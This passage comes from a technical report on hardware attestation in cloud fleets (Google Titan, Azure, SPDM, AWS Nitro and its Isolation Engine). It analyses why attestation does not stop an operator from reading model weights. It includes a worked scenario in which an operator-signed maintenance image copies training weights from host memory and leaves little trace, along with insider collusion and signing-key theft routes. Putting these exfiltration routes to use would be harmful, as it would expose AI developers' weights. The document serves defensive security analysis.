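2. It sends a request to each root of trust. Every request contains a fresh random number, called a nonce.
3. The BMC, or a similar component on the machine, passes each request to the right root of trust and sends back the signed replies.
4. The scheduler verifies the signatures and follows the certificates back to the authority in the policy. It compares the chip and firmware identities in those certificates with the expected ones.
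5. It checks that each reply contains the right nonce and compares the measurements with the policy.

The BMC relays messages in this process, and its firmware can have many vulnerabilities, but Google gives it no authority. If a compromised BMC alters a measurement, the signature no longer matches. If it resends an old reply, the nonce is wrong. If it discards the requests, the machine fails the check and gets no work. However, if someone had moved the listed NIC to another machine, a compromised BMC could forward the challenge there, because a signature shows which chip made it but not where that chip is.

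When every reply matches, the machine can receive jobs and user data. Google also grants it short-lived credentials for the job over a secure connection. Unlike the sealed credential, which identifies the machine, these credentials carry the privileges the job requires. Without them, the job can't do anything meaningful with other services on the network.

### Why the scheduler needs no outside service

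Google avoided keeping all policies in a central database for the scheduler to look up. Job schedulers have strict availability targets, and every service they depend on is another possible cause of an outage.

Suppose the scheduler had to contact a policy database, a key server and a revocation service, each available 99.9 percent of the time and failing independently. All three would be available at the same time 99.7 percent of the time. The scheduler would be unable to place work for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it needed only one of them.

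Google removes all three lookups. The machine being checked supplies the policy, which is safe because the machine can't forge the control plane's signature. The public keys for checking that signature come with the operating system image on the scheduler's own machine. Google distributes the list of revoked policies in advance, through the system it uses to revoke other credentials. The scheduler therefore needs only its local files and a connection to the machine it is checking.

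Under this arrangement, a machine could present an old policy with a valid signature, and a scheduler without the latest revocation list would accept it. How long this remains possible depends on how quickly Google distributes the list. Google says the system can push updates rapidly during an incident.

### When a machine fails

If any reply doesn't match, Google stops giving the machine customer jobs and alerts its repair system, which automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software. Google acknowledges that an attack could cause a failure but says, without giving figures, that "most attestation failures are due to bugs in software rollouts".

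If Google distributes a new kernel but the policies contain the measurement of a slightly different build, every machine that installs the update will fail attestation. One such mistake could take much of the fleet out of service if the rollout continued, so Google stops a rollout automatically when attestation failures rise and alerts its reliability engineers. If reinstalling the software doesn't fix the affected machines, the engineers return to the previous version or distribute a corrected one. The machines get customer work again only after they pass attestation.

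Automatic reinstallation suits a company whose failures are mostly its own mistakes, but is less suited to catching a careful attacker. Tampering on a single machine would look much like a bad installation, and reinstalling could erase the evidence. Azure requires staff to analyze each failure before a server returns to service, which preserves more evidence but takes more staff time.

### Platform and component roots of trust

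Members of the Open Compute Project, to which Microsoft contributed Cerberus, published a different design in 2020, in which a platform root of trust collects the evidence inside the server. Each peripheral, such as a NIC or a solid-state drive, has a component root of trust that verifies the peripheral's firmware at boot. The platform root of trust then requires every component to prove its identity and report its measurements, and compares the results with the owner's policy.

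*Project Cerberus* (Weimer and Hamdy, 2021), a draft by Microsoft engineers, describes how a platform root of trust checks a component. The root of trust first asks the component for hashes of its certificates and can skip downloading any certificate it has already validated. It then sends a challenge with a nonce, and the component returns a signed measurement of its firmware, secure boot keys and anti-rollback counters. A signed component manifest lists the acceptable values.

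Checking the hashes alone would not be enough, because a malicious card could present a genuine card's certificates, which the platform would recognize from an earlier check. But the malicious card would fail the challenge because it doesn't have the private key needed to sign the reply.

The server usually has to prove its integrity to an outside verifier as well. The Cerberus draft reserves some registers in the platform root of trust to record which manifests the root of trust used and what its component checks found. A verifier that reads only these registers must trust that the platform root of trust did the checks properly. Google's scheduler instead receives each component's signed reply and can check it directly.

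Checking inside the server has the advantage that it can happen before a component does any harm. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023), the Open Compute Project's requirements for these checks, describes two ways to start a server. In one, the platform holds the PCIe bus in reset while it checks the devices over a separate connection, so a malicious network card can't use the bus to reach host memory. In the other, all devices start normally, but the server stays out of production until they pass. Google's check before scheduling resembles this second method.

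Palmer and colleagues let the operator decide whether to repair a device that fails, isolate it, disable it, or admit it with a notice. Some servers on the market use the result at startup, and HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* describes a setting that controls how the server boots based on the results from its devices. Palmer and colleagues' requirements also make it optional to compare the devices found with a list of the devices expected. An operator who skips that comparison can confirm that every card is genuine and still miss that someone has replaced one.

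The two arrangements are compatible, and OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for platform roots of trust, supports both. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes a verifier inside the server that examines NICs, storage controllers and accelerators without a network connection, and it also allows a remote verifier to examine them.

### What SPDM carries

A server may contain parts from a dozen suppliers, so the verifier needs a common way to check them. Google's Titan interfaces are proprietary. In a talk summary published by the Trusted Computing Group, two Google engineers called this a problem when the company wants to use off-the-shelf hardware.

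The usual common language is SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, from the standards body DMTF. In SPDM, a requester asks questions and a responder, such as a NIC, answers them. DMTF's *DSP0274 1.4.0*, the May 2025 version of the specification, lets a requester do five things:

- find out which security features and algorithms the device supports
- authenticate the device's identity, usually through a certificate chain and a signed challenge
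- retrieve measurements of its firmware and configuration
- agree on keys for an encrypted session with it
- receive notices when certain events occur

SPDM carries the evidence, but the specification doesn't define which firmware is acceptable or what to do with a device that fails. In Google's system, the attestation policy defines both. Google has contributed changes to Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers, so that a verifier outside the machine can use SPDM through the BMC. Inside its machines, Google still uses a variety of protocols and connections.

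SPDM has supported identity and measurements since version 1.0, encrypted sessions since 1.1, and event notices since 1.3, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). Version 1.4 added algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Drives using the older SAS and SATA connections had no way to exchange SPDM messages at first. SNIA's *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025) reports that DMTF published a method for them in May 2025. SPDM became an international standard in 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

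Products lag behind the specification. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, revised in March 2026, lists SPDM support on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 NICs, on BlueField-3, and on a switch chip that connects GPUs. These devices use SPDM 1.1, although Palmer and colleagues had required at least version 1.2 in 2023. The difference matters because version 1.2 introduced the standard commands for installing new certificates, which an operator needs to add its own identity to a card.

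NVIDIA also publishes the expected measurements for its NIC firmware so that others can build their own verifiers. This gives a weight owner reference values that don't come from the operator. The owner would still need the operator to forward its challenges to the cards, but the operator, like Google's BMC, can relay them without being trusted.

### A server with a swapped NIC

Suppose a NIC in one of Google's servers fails and a technician replaces it with a spare of the same model. The spare is genuine and has the current firmware, but the repair record hasn't yet reached the control plane. The serial numbers and measurements in this example are invented.

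| Field | Old policy | Reply from the new NIC | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity root certificate | NIC maker | NIC maker | NIC maker |
| Hardware identity | NIC-1041 | **NIC-2207** | NIC-2207 |
| Firmware identity | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Measurement of NIC firmware | a41f | a41f | a41f |
| Location | Slot 3 | Not in reply | Slot 3 |
| Revocation serial number | 5001 | Not in reply | 5002 |

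The server starts normally, its main processor boots the approved kernel, and the scheduler sends its challenges. The new NIC returns a valid signature with the right nonce, its certificates chain to the NIC maker, and its firmware matches. Only its hardware identity is wrong, but that is enough to fail the whole machine. The scheduler withholds the job, and the repair system receives an alert that can identify slot 3.

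The fix is to add NIC-2207 to the hardware model. Reinstalling the server's software won't help, because it doesn't change the NIC's identity. After the model is updated, the control plane generates policy 5002, signs it, writes it to the server and revokes policy 5001. The scheduler then sends fresh challenges, every field matches, and the server receives the job and its credentials.

Revoking the old policy matters little here, because leaving it in force would only allow the old card to return. It would matter much more if policy 5001 permitted firmware with a known vulnerability.

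A genuine spare might cause further trouble. After a year in a warehouse, its firmware could be out of date, and the server would keep failing until someone updated the card. Its certificates might also have expired. Palmer and colleagues list this among the questions each operator has to settle for itself.

The first failure would look the same if an intruder had installed NIC-2207. The cryptography identifies the card, but the repair process determines whether it belongs there. Anyone who can change the records in the hardware model can therefore get another genuine card accepted, so those records need as much protection as the key that signs the policies.

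### What a pass establishes about a NIC

A pass is good evidence that the NIC is the specific card recorded in the hardware model and that it booted the firmware the operator approved. If the card's root of trust is sound, this rules out counterfeit cards, unrecorded swaps and altered firmware images.

Boot measurements may not reveal an intruder who takes over the NIC's firmware while it is running, as is also true of a server's kernel. Palmer and colleagues require a device that resets to notify the platform, which must then repeat the whole check. They also recommend that devices record security-relevant changes made while they are running, such as turning on debugging, and answer new challenges at any time.

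Passing this check doesn't establish that the NIC's traffic is encrypted. NVIDIA's five reference values for the ConnectX-7 are a format version number and hashes of four levels of boot firmware. None records whether encryption is on. Two NICs with the same firmware would produce the same five values even if one sent encrypted traffic and the other sent model weights unencrypted.

SPDM's encrypted sessions protect messages between the two parties to the session, for example a BMC and a NIC, but not the packets that the NIC then sends to another server, so they don't fill this gap. Similarly, SNIA describes the storage version's encrypted messages as "not intended for disk IO", the ordinary reading and writing of data. Some NICs may not offer such sessions at all. A 2025 copy of NVIDIA's documentation lists eight SPDM commands for its network devices, none of which sets up a session key.

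Even when a NIC passes its checks, its identity and firmware measurements don't show where the keys for encrypted traffic came from or who has a copy. Software on the server can encrypt data before it reaches the NIC, or the NIC can encrypt it with keys that other software supplies. In an ordinary fleet, the operator controls the software that manages the keys, so the operator can decrypt traffic that someone tapping the cable couldn't read.

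## Why a machine that passes every check can still show its operator the weights

When a server passes attestation, its hardware and boot software match a signed policy. In a fleet integrity program, the operator writes that policy, so the operator decides whether it allows software that can copy model weights to them.

### One company in three roles

In both Google's fleet and Azure, the operator sets the policy, verifies machines against it and issues the credentials. Google's control plane writes and signs each machine's policy, and a job scheduler in Google's internal cloud acts as the verifier. In Azure, Microsoft runs the Host Attestation Service as the verifier.

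Writing the policy is the most powerful of these roles. An honest verifier accepts whatever a validly signed policy lists, and an honest credential service then issues the credentials. A weight owner therefore gains little from having an outside company run the verifier if that company still applies the operator's policy.

Integrity doesn't imply confidentiality. Let P be the set of software images that the policy allows, and let m be the image that a machine booted.

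1. A successful check shows that m is in P.
2. Confidentiality from the operator requires that no image in P can pass the weights to the operator.
3. The operator chooses P, and the check doesn't examine what the images in it do.
4. P can therefore include an image that reads the weights and sends them to the operator. A machine that boots this image passes the check and exposes the weights.

Measuring more components, or challenging them more often, gives better evidence that a machine booted an approved image, but it doesn't remove any image from the approved list. If an image on that list lets the operator read the weights, a machine running it will still pass. There are two ways to close this gap. Someone other than the operator can examine every approved image, or the hardware can keep the weights out of reach of the host's software, whichever image it booted.

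Google acknowledges a related limit when it writes that attestation "is only as good as the infrastructure that builds that software". It says it has invested heavily in its build pipeline so that the software reflects the company's intent. A weight owner who wants protection from Google also needs some assurance about that intent.

### A maintenance image that passes

Suppose servers in a training cluster keep crashing with memory faults, and the operator's engineers can't find the cause in the ordinary logs. They build a maintenance image from the usual kernel and a diagnostic tool that can read any part of host memory and send it to a support server. Such tools have legitimate uses. The measurements in this example are invented.

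The operator signs the image and issues a new policy that changes the expected measurement from the production kernel's 58b0 to the image's c7e2. The operator also seals new machine credentials to c7e2. The table compares the outcome with that of a technician installing the same tool without approval.

| Check | Image signed by the operator | Image installed by a technician alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verified boot | Passes, because the signature is valid | Fails, because there is no approved signature |
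| Kernel measurement | c7e2, as the new policy expects | c7e2, but the policy still expects 58b0 |
| NIC and BMC identities | Match | Match |
| Sealed credential | Unlocks | Stays encrypted |
| Scheduler's decision | Sends the training job | Withholds all work |

The training job starts on the operator's maintenance image. When the training software writes a checkpoint, the weights pass through host memory, where the tool can copy them. For the trillion-parameter model from earlier, one full copy of the training state is spread over nine servers of eight accelerators each. If the tool rounds the weights to 16 bits, each server's share is about 220 GB, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in 18 seconds.

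Afterward, the operator restores the production image. The reboot resets the TPM's registers to zero, so the next attestation shows only 58b0. Records of past policies might reveal what happened, but the operator keeps them.

An outsider who saw the hash c7e2 during the run couldn't tell from it what the code does. To find the diagnostic tool, the outsider would need the image's source code and a way to confirm that this source code builds an image with that hash.

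Google already reads cloud customers' memory through Virtual Machine Threat Detection, a security service built into the hypervisor. According to Google Cloud, the service scans each virtual machine's memory when the machine is created and every 30 minutes after that, looking for cryptocurrency miners and for malware hidden in the kernel. It does this without pausing the machine, installing anything in it or using its processor time. It also clones the machine's disks into projects that Google owns and scans the copies at least once a day.

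Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* explains that the service began as an opt-in preview. Customers of the security product's Premium tier now get it automatically and can turn it off. Google says that automated systems process the data and analyze only what they need to detect threats. The service shows that an approved hypervisor on ordinary production machines can read a customer's memory while the customer's software runs, though none of this suggests misuse. The service can't scan Google's Confidential VMs, which run in TEEs.

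### Six routes to readable weights

On a machine without a TEE, the operator may not need a special image, because ordinary software and hardware offer several ways to get the weights. Designers mostly built fleet checks to address a different problem. *Common Security Threats v1.0* (Edery, King and colleagues, 2020) sets out the threats that the Open Compute Project's security designs address, and names firmware as the main asset to protect. That version excludes attacks on running software and leaks of secrets from a running system. For the leaks, it suggests other measures, such as encrypting memory.

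The host kernel or hypervisor controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so it can read all of it. Fleet integrity checks establish that it is an approved version, and Azure also restricts which drivers may load after startup. The operator can still use anything the approved version and its drivers can do, including the kind of scanning that Google's service performs.

**Device memory access.** Cards on the PCIe bus can read host memory directly unless a hardware unit called the IOMMU limits them to certain addresses. Google says its firmware configures the IOMMU to block hostile devices plugged in to read memory, and that it is adding encryption on the PCIe bus. Attestation confirms that each card is the expected one. But the kernel sets the limits once the machine is running, so an operator's kernel can open any region of memory to an approved card. Training needs some of this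 access for traffic between servers.

**Debug interfaces.** Processors have built-in debugging features that, according to Google, give "the highest conceivable level of data access in server systems". Google says it needs these features for business continuity, but it leaves debug ports off its motherboards. Google's and Azure's checks both reject machines with the wrong debug settings. However, each operator decides which settings are right for its own fleet and could write a policy that permits debugging on chosen machines.

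Operators need remote logins, monitoring agents and update tools to run a fleet. Fleet integrity programs check the BMC's firmware and whatever parts of these tools are in the measured image, but they don't evaluate the commands an authorized administrator sends later. Separate access rules govern those commands. Microsoft staff, for example, have no default access to customer data and no accounts on customers' virtual machines, but they can be granted temporary permission for support cases. Such rules limit who may use the tools and when, but the tools remain on the machine.

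Google's key management service can require the right hardware identity and firmware before it releases disk keys to a storage server. A stolen disk is then useless, and a server with altered firmware can't get the keys. But an approved server does get them, and Google runs both that server and the key service. Customers can supply or manage their own disk keys, which prevents Google's threat scanner from reading those disks. Even then, once the training software decrypts a checkpoint to resume a run, the hypervisor can access the weights.

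**Unencrypted links.** Google encrypts customer data that passes through its network switches, but says that some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses proprietary protection instead. Fleet integrity adds evidence about the NICs' firmware but not about who holds the encryption keys. Links inside the server may also carry unencrypted data. Exposure can be accidental, and Microsoft gives the example of a network team that sees customer data while capturing packets to troubleshoot a problem.

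### Rogue employees and the organization

Fleet integrity programs can stop some insiders as well as outsiders. Google and Microsoft both name malicious insiders among the threats they defend against. The technician in the maintenance example can touch the server but can't sign images or policies, and so ends up with a machine that receives no jobs or credentials.

Google also defends against people with more power than a technician. Its threat list includes "rogue control plane insiders", employees who misuse the systems that manage the fleet. Revoking flawed firmware through Titan and binding credentials to one machine limit what such a person can do. Google also requires several people to approve administrative actions. It protects the signing keys of most services with root keys that it stores offline in safes or holds in memory across a group of servers.

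These measures restrict individuals, but not the organization that holds the signing authority or a group large enough to use it. If two approvals are enough to release an image, two cooperating employees can release one that reads memory.

Edery and colleagues list back doors as a threat, meaning unauthorized code that someone slips into firmware before the manufacturer signs it. They rely on secure boot, attestation or secure updates against most threats on their list. For this one, they can only recommend good development practices, because code with a valid signature passes every later check.

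Google treats boot verification and isolation from administrators as separate protections. In a table of security benefits, it credits Titan and Caliptra with "verification that the expected binaries are running", and confidential computing enclaves, its name for TEEs, with isolating workloads from system software and "administrative human access". Google wouldn't need a separate component to keep administrators out if an approved boot were enough. It also uses enclaves to isolate its own systems for authorizing access and supplying keys from anyone with root privileges on the underlying machines, which presumably pass the same boot checks as the rest of the fleet.

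Google, however, says in the document that its offload processors, chips that take over storage and network work from the host, also help keep administrators out of customer environments, because staff can reach data only through defined interfaces. Amazon makes a similar but stronger claim about its Nitro design. Such limits can protect customers from many employees. But Google designs, signs and updates the processors' software, so protection from Google itself still depends on what it chooses to sign.

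### Rented and owned fleets

Google's description of its fleet check includes no step where tenants see the policy or the evidence. Seeing them would help only a little, because tenants would learn that the server runs an image Google approved, which they probably assumed already.

The operator may also be a competitor. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, also competes with Anthropic and sells rival models through its Bedrock platform. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, said that Amazon is losing that competition, so a setback for the leader wouldn't hurt it much. This is evidence that Amazon has a motive to take weights, but not that it has tried to.

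Confidential computing lets a tenant take over part of the operator's role. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* says that a customer can use Google's verifier or Intel's, or build its own. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025), a paper from an industry group, warns that customers may not be fully protected from a malicious cloud provider if that provider runs the verifier. It suggests using a separate verifier, splitting the job among several parties, or continuously auditing the provider's verifier. The tenant also has to set the policy, for the reason given above.

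A company that trains on its own fleet has to restrain groups of its own staff instead. It can assign the policy, the verifier and the credential service to teams that don't share administrators, but this helps only if each team checks something independently. Google's credential service partly does this by comparing a machine's boot policy with the software versions the automation requested. It would still issue a credential for the maintenance image if someone entered that image as the intended version. A useful second check would require another team to review what the image can do before the credential service accepts it.

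### The case for accepting the gap

A weight owner could reasonably decide to accept these risks. A cloud company that stole a customer's model would break its contract and probably commit a crime. If the theft were discovered, it would also damage a business that depends on customers trusting it with their data. The operator has its own reasons to vet the people who can reach sensitive machines and to keep their number small.

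Anthropic appears to have accepted at least part of this gap. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of safety and security commitments, the company promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. In late 2025 Habryka, writing on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all hosted its Claude models, and Habryka thought that an espionage team at any of them could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it. Anthropic staff replied that the policy did not cover this scenario because it excluded "sophisticated insiders". One of them was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups and doubted that executives would approve such a theft, but acknowledged that the risk could matter more as AI became more capable.

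Habryka also thought the theft unlikely. He guessed there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, who debated him on Twitter, put the chance near zero because executives would face prison and the company would suffer permanent damage. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests despite the consequences, and asked readers to imagine a case with higher stakes, where 30 percent of a cloud company's value depends on having the best model, stealing weights raises its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent.

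The expected gain in that case is 3 percent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the theft loses money only if discovery costs more than 30 percent of the company's value. With a chance below 3 percent, the theft would be profitable even if discovery destroyed the company. The case is imagined, and the figures ignore prison, which executives can't treat as a business expense. But they show how heavily deterrence depends on detection, and the operator of an ordinary fleet keeps most of the evidence.

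Deterrence is probably strong against a large cloud company deliberately stealing from a customer. It is much weaker when the operator isn't free to refuse, when the people who act don't bear the company's losses, or when someone else has gained control of the signing system.

#### Legal compulsion

In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. The Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* explains that the order required Apple to send that phone modified software, not to decrypt the phone, which Apple had said it couldn't do. The software would let the FBI try every passcode without delays or automatic erasure. The FBI needed Apple because the phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after it got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether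 Apple had to comply.

The modified iPhone software is similar to the maintenance image, because in both cases the device works as designed and the company's signature gives access. A cloud operator is in a weaker position to resist a court order than Apple was, because on servers without TEEs it may be able to read the data without writing new software. A contract with the tenant can't override a valid court order, and customers are less likely to blame a company for obeying one.

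The tenant might not hear about it through the usual channel either. Azure's Customer Lockbox sends a customer an approval request before a Microsoft engineer opens the customer's data, and the request expires if it isn't approved within four days. Microsoft says that outside legal demands and emergencies, such as a major outage or the investigation of a security incident, don't trigger these requests. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted the same exceptions in April and recommended that customers manage their encryption keys carefully. Doing so helps protect stored data, but not weights in a server's memory during training.

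Governments can also pressure companies without going to court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk when it refused. That dispute wasn't about weights, but a government could put similar pressure on a cloud operator to get them.

#### Collusion

The threat of a ruined reputation deters a company because the company would bear the loss. It has less effect on a few employees who sell weights to a foreign government and expect to escape detection. They only need to get a malicious image and policy signed, not corrupt the whole fleet program. The verifier will then approve machines running that image, and the credential service will issue them credentials, just as for legitimate machines.

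Records can make it riskier for insiders to approve a maintenance image that exposes the weights. The Confidential Computing Consortium calls for tamper-evident logs that show who approved each policy change and which policy the verifier used for each decision. Such a log would preserve the maintenance image's measurement and the names of the people who approved it, even after the servers returned to the production image. The log deters very little if those insiders can delete entries or if nobody else reads them, and it can't recover weights that have already been taken.

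#### Compromise of the signing system

An outsider who steals signing authority can act as the operator without being bound by any of its contracts. In 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email accounts, including some at US government departments. The Record reports that the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later found that Microsoft still couldn't show how the group had obtained the key, which dated from 2016.

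That key signed account logins, not server software, so the case doesn't show that Azure's boot checks failed. Someone who stole an image-signing key would also have to get the image onto the servers and a matching policy into the fleet's systems. Still, a company with Microsoft's resources lost an important key and couldn't explain how. Edery and colleagues propose revoking a stolen key, but the operator can do that only after learning of the theft. Until then, the fleet would accept the thief's image.

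An operator doesn't clearly benefit from keeping its access to the weights. If its signing authority couldn't expose them, a stolen key would be worth less, and the operator could truthfully tell a court that it cannot read the weights.

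## Operator access removed by design and by procedure

The maintenance image in the earlier example worked because the operator's engineers had a tool for reading memory and a way to run it on a production server. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its servers so that staff have neither. Google relies more on rules about which software may run and who must approve it. Both companies still build and sign the software that enforces these limits.

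### Inside an AWS Nitro server

AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. In 2017 it introduced a server design for EC2 called Nitro. The processors and memory on a Nitro server's main board run customers' work, while separate Nitro Cards, with their own processors and firmware, handle networking, storage and management. On an ordinary server the hypervisor does much of what the cards do, so it needs device drivers, network software and usually a way for administrators to log in. AWS can leave all three out of the Nitro hypervisor.

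AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how a server starts. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the root of trust. It verifies its own firmware stage by stage. If anything has changed, the data it needs to continue stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. The Nitro Security Chip, on the main board, holds the processors and the BMC in reset. The controller checks their firmware before signaling the chip to release them, much as Titan does in Google's servers. After startup, the security chip blocks unapproved changes to firmware on the main board, which matters when a customer rents a whole server with no hypervisor.

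The controller loads the Nitro Hypervisor, which divides memory and processor time among instances and assigns devices to them. The hypervisor has no shell, login or network software. Malicious code inside it would have to send stolen data out through the cards. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor and the controller only answer commands. Logs leave the server only when AWS's management systems request them, and any unprompted message raises an alarm.

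Staff manage the server through a fixed set of administrative interfaces. The controller authenticates and logs every request, and AWS says that none of the interfaces can return customer data. AWS acknowledges one drawback, which is that its engineers can't debug rare faults on the production server. They have to reproduce the fault on separate hardware, at the customer's request and with the customer's help. The engineers in the maintenance example could not have continued unless AWS built their tool into a new version of the hypervisor.

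The cards also encrypt stored data and, on newer instance types, network traffic between instances. They hold the keys in their own memory, where AWS says neither its operators nor the customer's code can read them. Checking an ordinary NIC doesn't establish who has the keys. AWS does address this, but its assurance depends on firmware that it writes itself. Traffic on direct links between accelerators doesn't pass through the cards, so they can't encrypt it.

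AWS restricts how its own engineers change Nitro System software. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one other team member and one experienced EC2 engineer review every change. Nobody can bypass the automated checks that follow. Only the automated pipeline can use the signing key, and it logs each use. AWS then deploys new versions to the fleet in waves.

AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while instances are running, and customers barely notice. This lets AWS fix a vulnerability without stopping a training run that lasts months. But the software separating the customer's memory from AWS can also change during the run, without the reboots that the maintenance image required.

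### The NCC Group review

Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, says that AWS engaged NCC Group, a British security company, in the last quarter of 2022 to review the Nitro design. The review tested seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists in English. Shortened, they are:

1. No AWS employee can log in to the underlying server.
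2. No administrative interface can access customer content on it.
3. No employee can access customer content on the server's storage or on encrypted network volumes.
4. No employee can access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorization.
6. AWS always logs access to them.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

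Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the full report, that the design fully supported all seven claims. They interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and used an AWS system to read internal documents without taking copies. They didn't test anything or examine how AWS had implemented particular components. The hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, and physical security were out of scope. They wrote that they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them or confirm that the real system matched the design.

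Many systems have an emergency login or a procedure for switching protections off. Redford and Kuan reviewed Nitro's design and found that it rules out both. They also found limits on how many servers one person's requests can affect in a given period. But a design review can't find a programming error in the hypervisor or a function that the documents don't mention.

On the seventh claim, Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's procedures would stop a malicious operator or developer from adding unauthorized functions. They added that everyone with authority over the software has an incentive to prevent this. That reasoning applies to a rogue employee, but hardly to a function that AWS itself authorizes. NCC explicitly gave no assurance about later changes that AWS might choose, or be compelled, to make.

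### The Isolation Engine and its proof

NCC left the hypervisor out, and AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about part of it. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program, written in Rust, that runs beneath the hypervisor. It controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor still places instances and sets how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

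AWS used formal verification on the engine. In this method, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, not only the cases someone thought to test. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Under the proof's definition of confidentiality, a step preserves it if two machines that look identical to an observer before the step still look identical afterward. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two imaginary machines, each with one public register and one private register. The public registers match and the private ones differ, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private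 register has a certain value. The public registers no longer match, and the observer has learned something about the private ones. AWS proved that the engine's verified operations preserve confidentiality in this sense, except for information flows the specification permits.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, also reports that the verified operations behave as specified, never hit a runtime error, and are free of memory faults such as buffer overflows. The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and about 330,000 by 2026. Amazon compares their scale to that of seL4, a landmark project in operating system verification.

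The proof leaves out some things that matter for training. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that it covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, their power management and some handling of memory faults. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices such as accelerators and NICs, which can read host memory if the software allows it. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. It doesn't cover the Nitro Cards' firmware, although AWS has separately proved that the controller's code for parsing network messages is free of memory errors.

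The hardware requirement is a bigger limit. The engine runs only on instances with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor, and the first such instances, M9g and M9gd, appeared in 2026. The instances a lab would rent for large-scale training, such as P5, P6 and Trn2, use processors from AMD, Intel or NVIDIA.

On Graviton5, the engine reduces the amount of AWS code a customer has to trust. An engineer who hid a memory-reading function elsewhere in the hypervisor would still need the engine's permission to use it. But AWS could replace the engine itself, since AWS signs that too. Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. They would also need a way to confirm that the engine on a given server is the one they inspected.

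### What a customer can verify

In September 2025, AWS launched instance attestation, which lets customers check what software an instance booted (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains the procedure.

1. The customer builds a machine image containing the operating system and programs it wants, and calculates the image's expected measurements.
2. The customer starts an instance from that image. NitroTPM, a TPM that Nitro provides to each instance, records what actually boots.
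3. The instance requests a signed attestation document with these measurements and includes a public key of its own.
4. A verifier compares the measurements with the expected ones. If they match, it can release a decryption key, encrypted so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

A lab could use this to build an image that its own staff cannot log in to, and release the key that decrypts its checkpoints only to instances running that image. An employee's account would then not be enough to obtain the weights, whether the employee used it or an outsider stole it.

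The attestation document offers much less assurance against AWS itself. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document, and according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the signature's certificates lead to a root authority that AWS runs. The document doesn't include a measurement of the hypervisor. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the two registers normally used for the earliest boot code always hold constant values, so that AWS can update this code without breaking its customers' policies. If AWS installed a hypervisor that copied memory, that hypervisor could sign a document with the same measurements as one from a hypervisor that didn't.

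Customers can use AWS's key management service as the verifier, so that AWS signs the evidence, checks it and releases the key. They can also build their own verifier or use an outside key service. Either alternative keeps the key out of AWS's key management service, but the verifier still depends on AWS's signature.

| Question | What the customer can rely on |
|---|---|
| Which operating system and programs did the instance boot? | The customer's own measurements, in a document that AWS's hypervisor signs |
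| Can the customer's own staff log in? | The contents of the image, which the customer chose |
| Which hypervisor is running underneath? | AWS's word |
| Does that hypervisor keep AWS out of memory? | AWS's word, plus the proof on Graviton5 instances |
| Do the Nitro Cards keep encryption keys from AWS staff? | AWS's word, plus NCC's review of the design |

Most current training instances support attestation. As of July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed the P5 and P6 families, which use NVIDIA GPUs, and the Trn2 family, which uses AWS's Trainium2 chips. It didn't list the newer Trn3 servers. A full Trn3 system has up to 20.7 TB of accelerator memory, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier needs 14 TB for its working weights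 and training state, so a single system without listed attestation support could hold all of it.

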